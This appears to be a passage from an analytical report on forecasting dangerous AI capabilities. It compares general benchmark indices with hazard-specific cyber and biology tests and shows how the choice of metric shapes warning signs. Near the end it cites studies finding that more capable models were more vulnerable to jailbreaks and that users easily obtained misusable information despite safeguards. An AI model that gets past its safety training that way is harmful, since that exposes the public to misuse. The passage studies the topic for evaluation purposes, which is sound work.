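Productivity may have grown a great deal between April and October. AI may also help in ways that the staff's estimates miss, for example by getting more out of each experiment. Or Anthropic's estimate of how much progress depends on people may be wrong. Outsiders can't tell, because most of the evidence is internal to Anthropic. OpenAI's published figures on its own researchers' tasks suggest slower growth, at least from June to October 2026.

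Independent tests such as RE-Bench do not rely on company data, but they can leave forecasters with few scores to work from. Pimpale and colleagues had METR's scores for only eight models, and their interval for the date of expert-level performance is almost eight years wide.

### Direct measures have scales too

A forecaster who replaces the ECI with a count of completed attacks still has to decide what to count. Suppose a range has 32 steps and a model has the same chance of success at each one. Suppose also that each attempt costs $100 and ends at the first failed step. These invented figures show how differently three reasonable measures respond to the same improvement.

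| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Attempts that finish all 32 | Cost per finished attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% | $2,900 |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | $520 |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% | $190 |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% | $140 |

When a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, the average number of steps it completes rises by about three quarters, while the share of attacks it finishes rises more than fivefold. A chart of completed steps gives an earlier warning, because a chart of finished attacks stays near zero at first and then jumps, even when the model improves gradually.

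The biology trial shows a similar pattern in real data. Participants with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, but no more likely to complete the core sequence. Someone could accurately call this early evidence of danger by counting stages, or a null result by counting completed sequences.

Cost can also differ with no difference in ability. In AISI's comparison of open and closed models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 always solved the same set of cyber tasks, but one cost about 45 times as much as the other. Success also depends on the token budget. AISI plots the steps completed on "The Last Ones" against tokens spent, up to 100 million, and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

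Measures of AI research have the same difficulty. If AI does a share s of the work in no time and people do the rest at their old speed, research becomes

speedup = 1 / (1 − s)

times as fast. Going from 0 to 50% of the work doubles the speed, and so does going from 90% to 95%. A company that reports a steady rise in the share of work done by AI could be describing a speedup that starts slowly and then becomes enormous.

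The best scale depends on who would use the ability. An attacker with many tries cares about cost per success. An AI that gets only one try needs reliability, which Fogelson and colleagues describe measuring by counting the "nines" in the success rate. On this scale, the step from 90% to 99% is as large as the step from 99% to 99.9%, though the second adds only 0.9 percentage points.

### A general metric or a separate test for each danger?

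Supporters of a general metric can point out that hazard tests cover only the dangers people have thought of. If models that improve at mathematics, coding and science also tend to improve at things nobody measures, a rise in the general index is a reason to look for new dangers. General indices also have records going back years, whereas AISI had nearly exhausted its cyber suite a few months after it began to report a trend. A single index also leaves less room for cherry-picking than dozens of hazard tests.

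One argument for separate tests is that people can debate what the results mean. Biologists can debate a threshold such as "an amateur can do this in a laboratory", but not an ECI of 170. A particular danger can also speed up while the general index stays on trend, as cyber ability has. A developer might train a specialised model that is dangerous in one field but unremarkable on average.

Some developers combine general benchmarks with tests for specific dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy under which a company first screens models with general benchmarks for reasoning, planning, software engineering and similar skills, which it regards as precursors of dangerous ones. The company then uses deeper tests to rate the model's risk as low, medium, high or critical for each danger. For weapons, one sign of high risk is that the model gives "meaningful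 uplift" to someone with a scientific education trying to build a known threat.

This arrangement saves effort and covers some unforeseen dangers, but the screen will miss a specialised model unless the company sets a low cutoff. The company also doesn't define "meaningful" precisely enough to settle whether the 1.4-fold effect in the biology trial would count. Without a numerical threshold, a forecaster can't calculate how far away it is.

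The two sides disagree mainly about how far a particular ability can get ahead of the general trend. If the lead is usually a few months, as the back-test errors suggest for ordinary benchmarks, a general index with a safety margin is good enough for most purposes. If it is a year or more, the margin needed would make the index nearly useless. Cyber is the best-documented case so far, and AISI can't tell how far ahead Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are because the models solved almost everything in the suite.

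A direct test seems to be the better measure of a danger that people can describe, as long as the best models still fail some of its tasks. A general metric is then most useful for spotting when a direct test needs replacing, and for tracking dangers that have no direct test. A broad benchmark index is the strongest candidate for this role, because the benchmark factor best predicted other scores in the back-tests. Task horizons are easier to interpret, but they cover fewer kinds of work and no longer give reliable values for the best models.

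### What no measure of ability includes

All of these metrics measure what a system can do when asked. Danger also depends on what the system is inclined to do, who can use it, and what it can access. Ren and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be somewhat more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. The correlations between general ability and resistance to jailbreaks were between −0.28 and −0.43.

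Safeguards can fail even when users don't use tricks to get around them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, although the models had their ordinary protections. A given level of knowledge is more dangerous if almost anyone can obtain it.

The choice of scale also matters when measuring a model's inclination to misbehave. Fogelson and colleagues consider a test that counts how often a model misbehaves. The expected harm is that frequency multiplied by the harm per incident, which may grow as models become more capable. If a developer halves the frequency every year while the harm per incident triples, the test will show rapid improvement even though the expected harm grows by half each year.

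Reach is easier to change than ability or inclination. A model has the same ECI whether it runs on an isolated computer or has passwords for a company's servers. The danger threshold moves up on every scale of ability when defenders improve their networks, and down when companies give their AI systems more access. Either change can alter the lead time even if every capability score stays the same.
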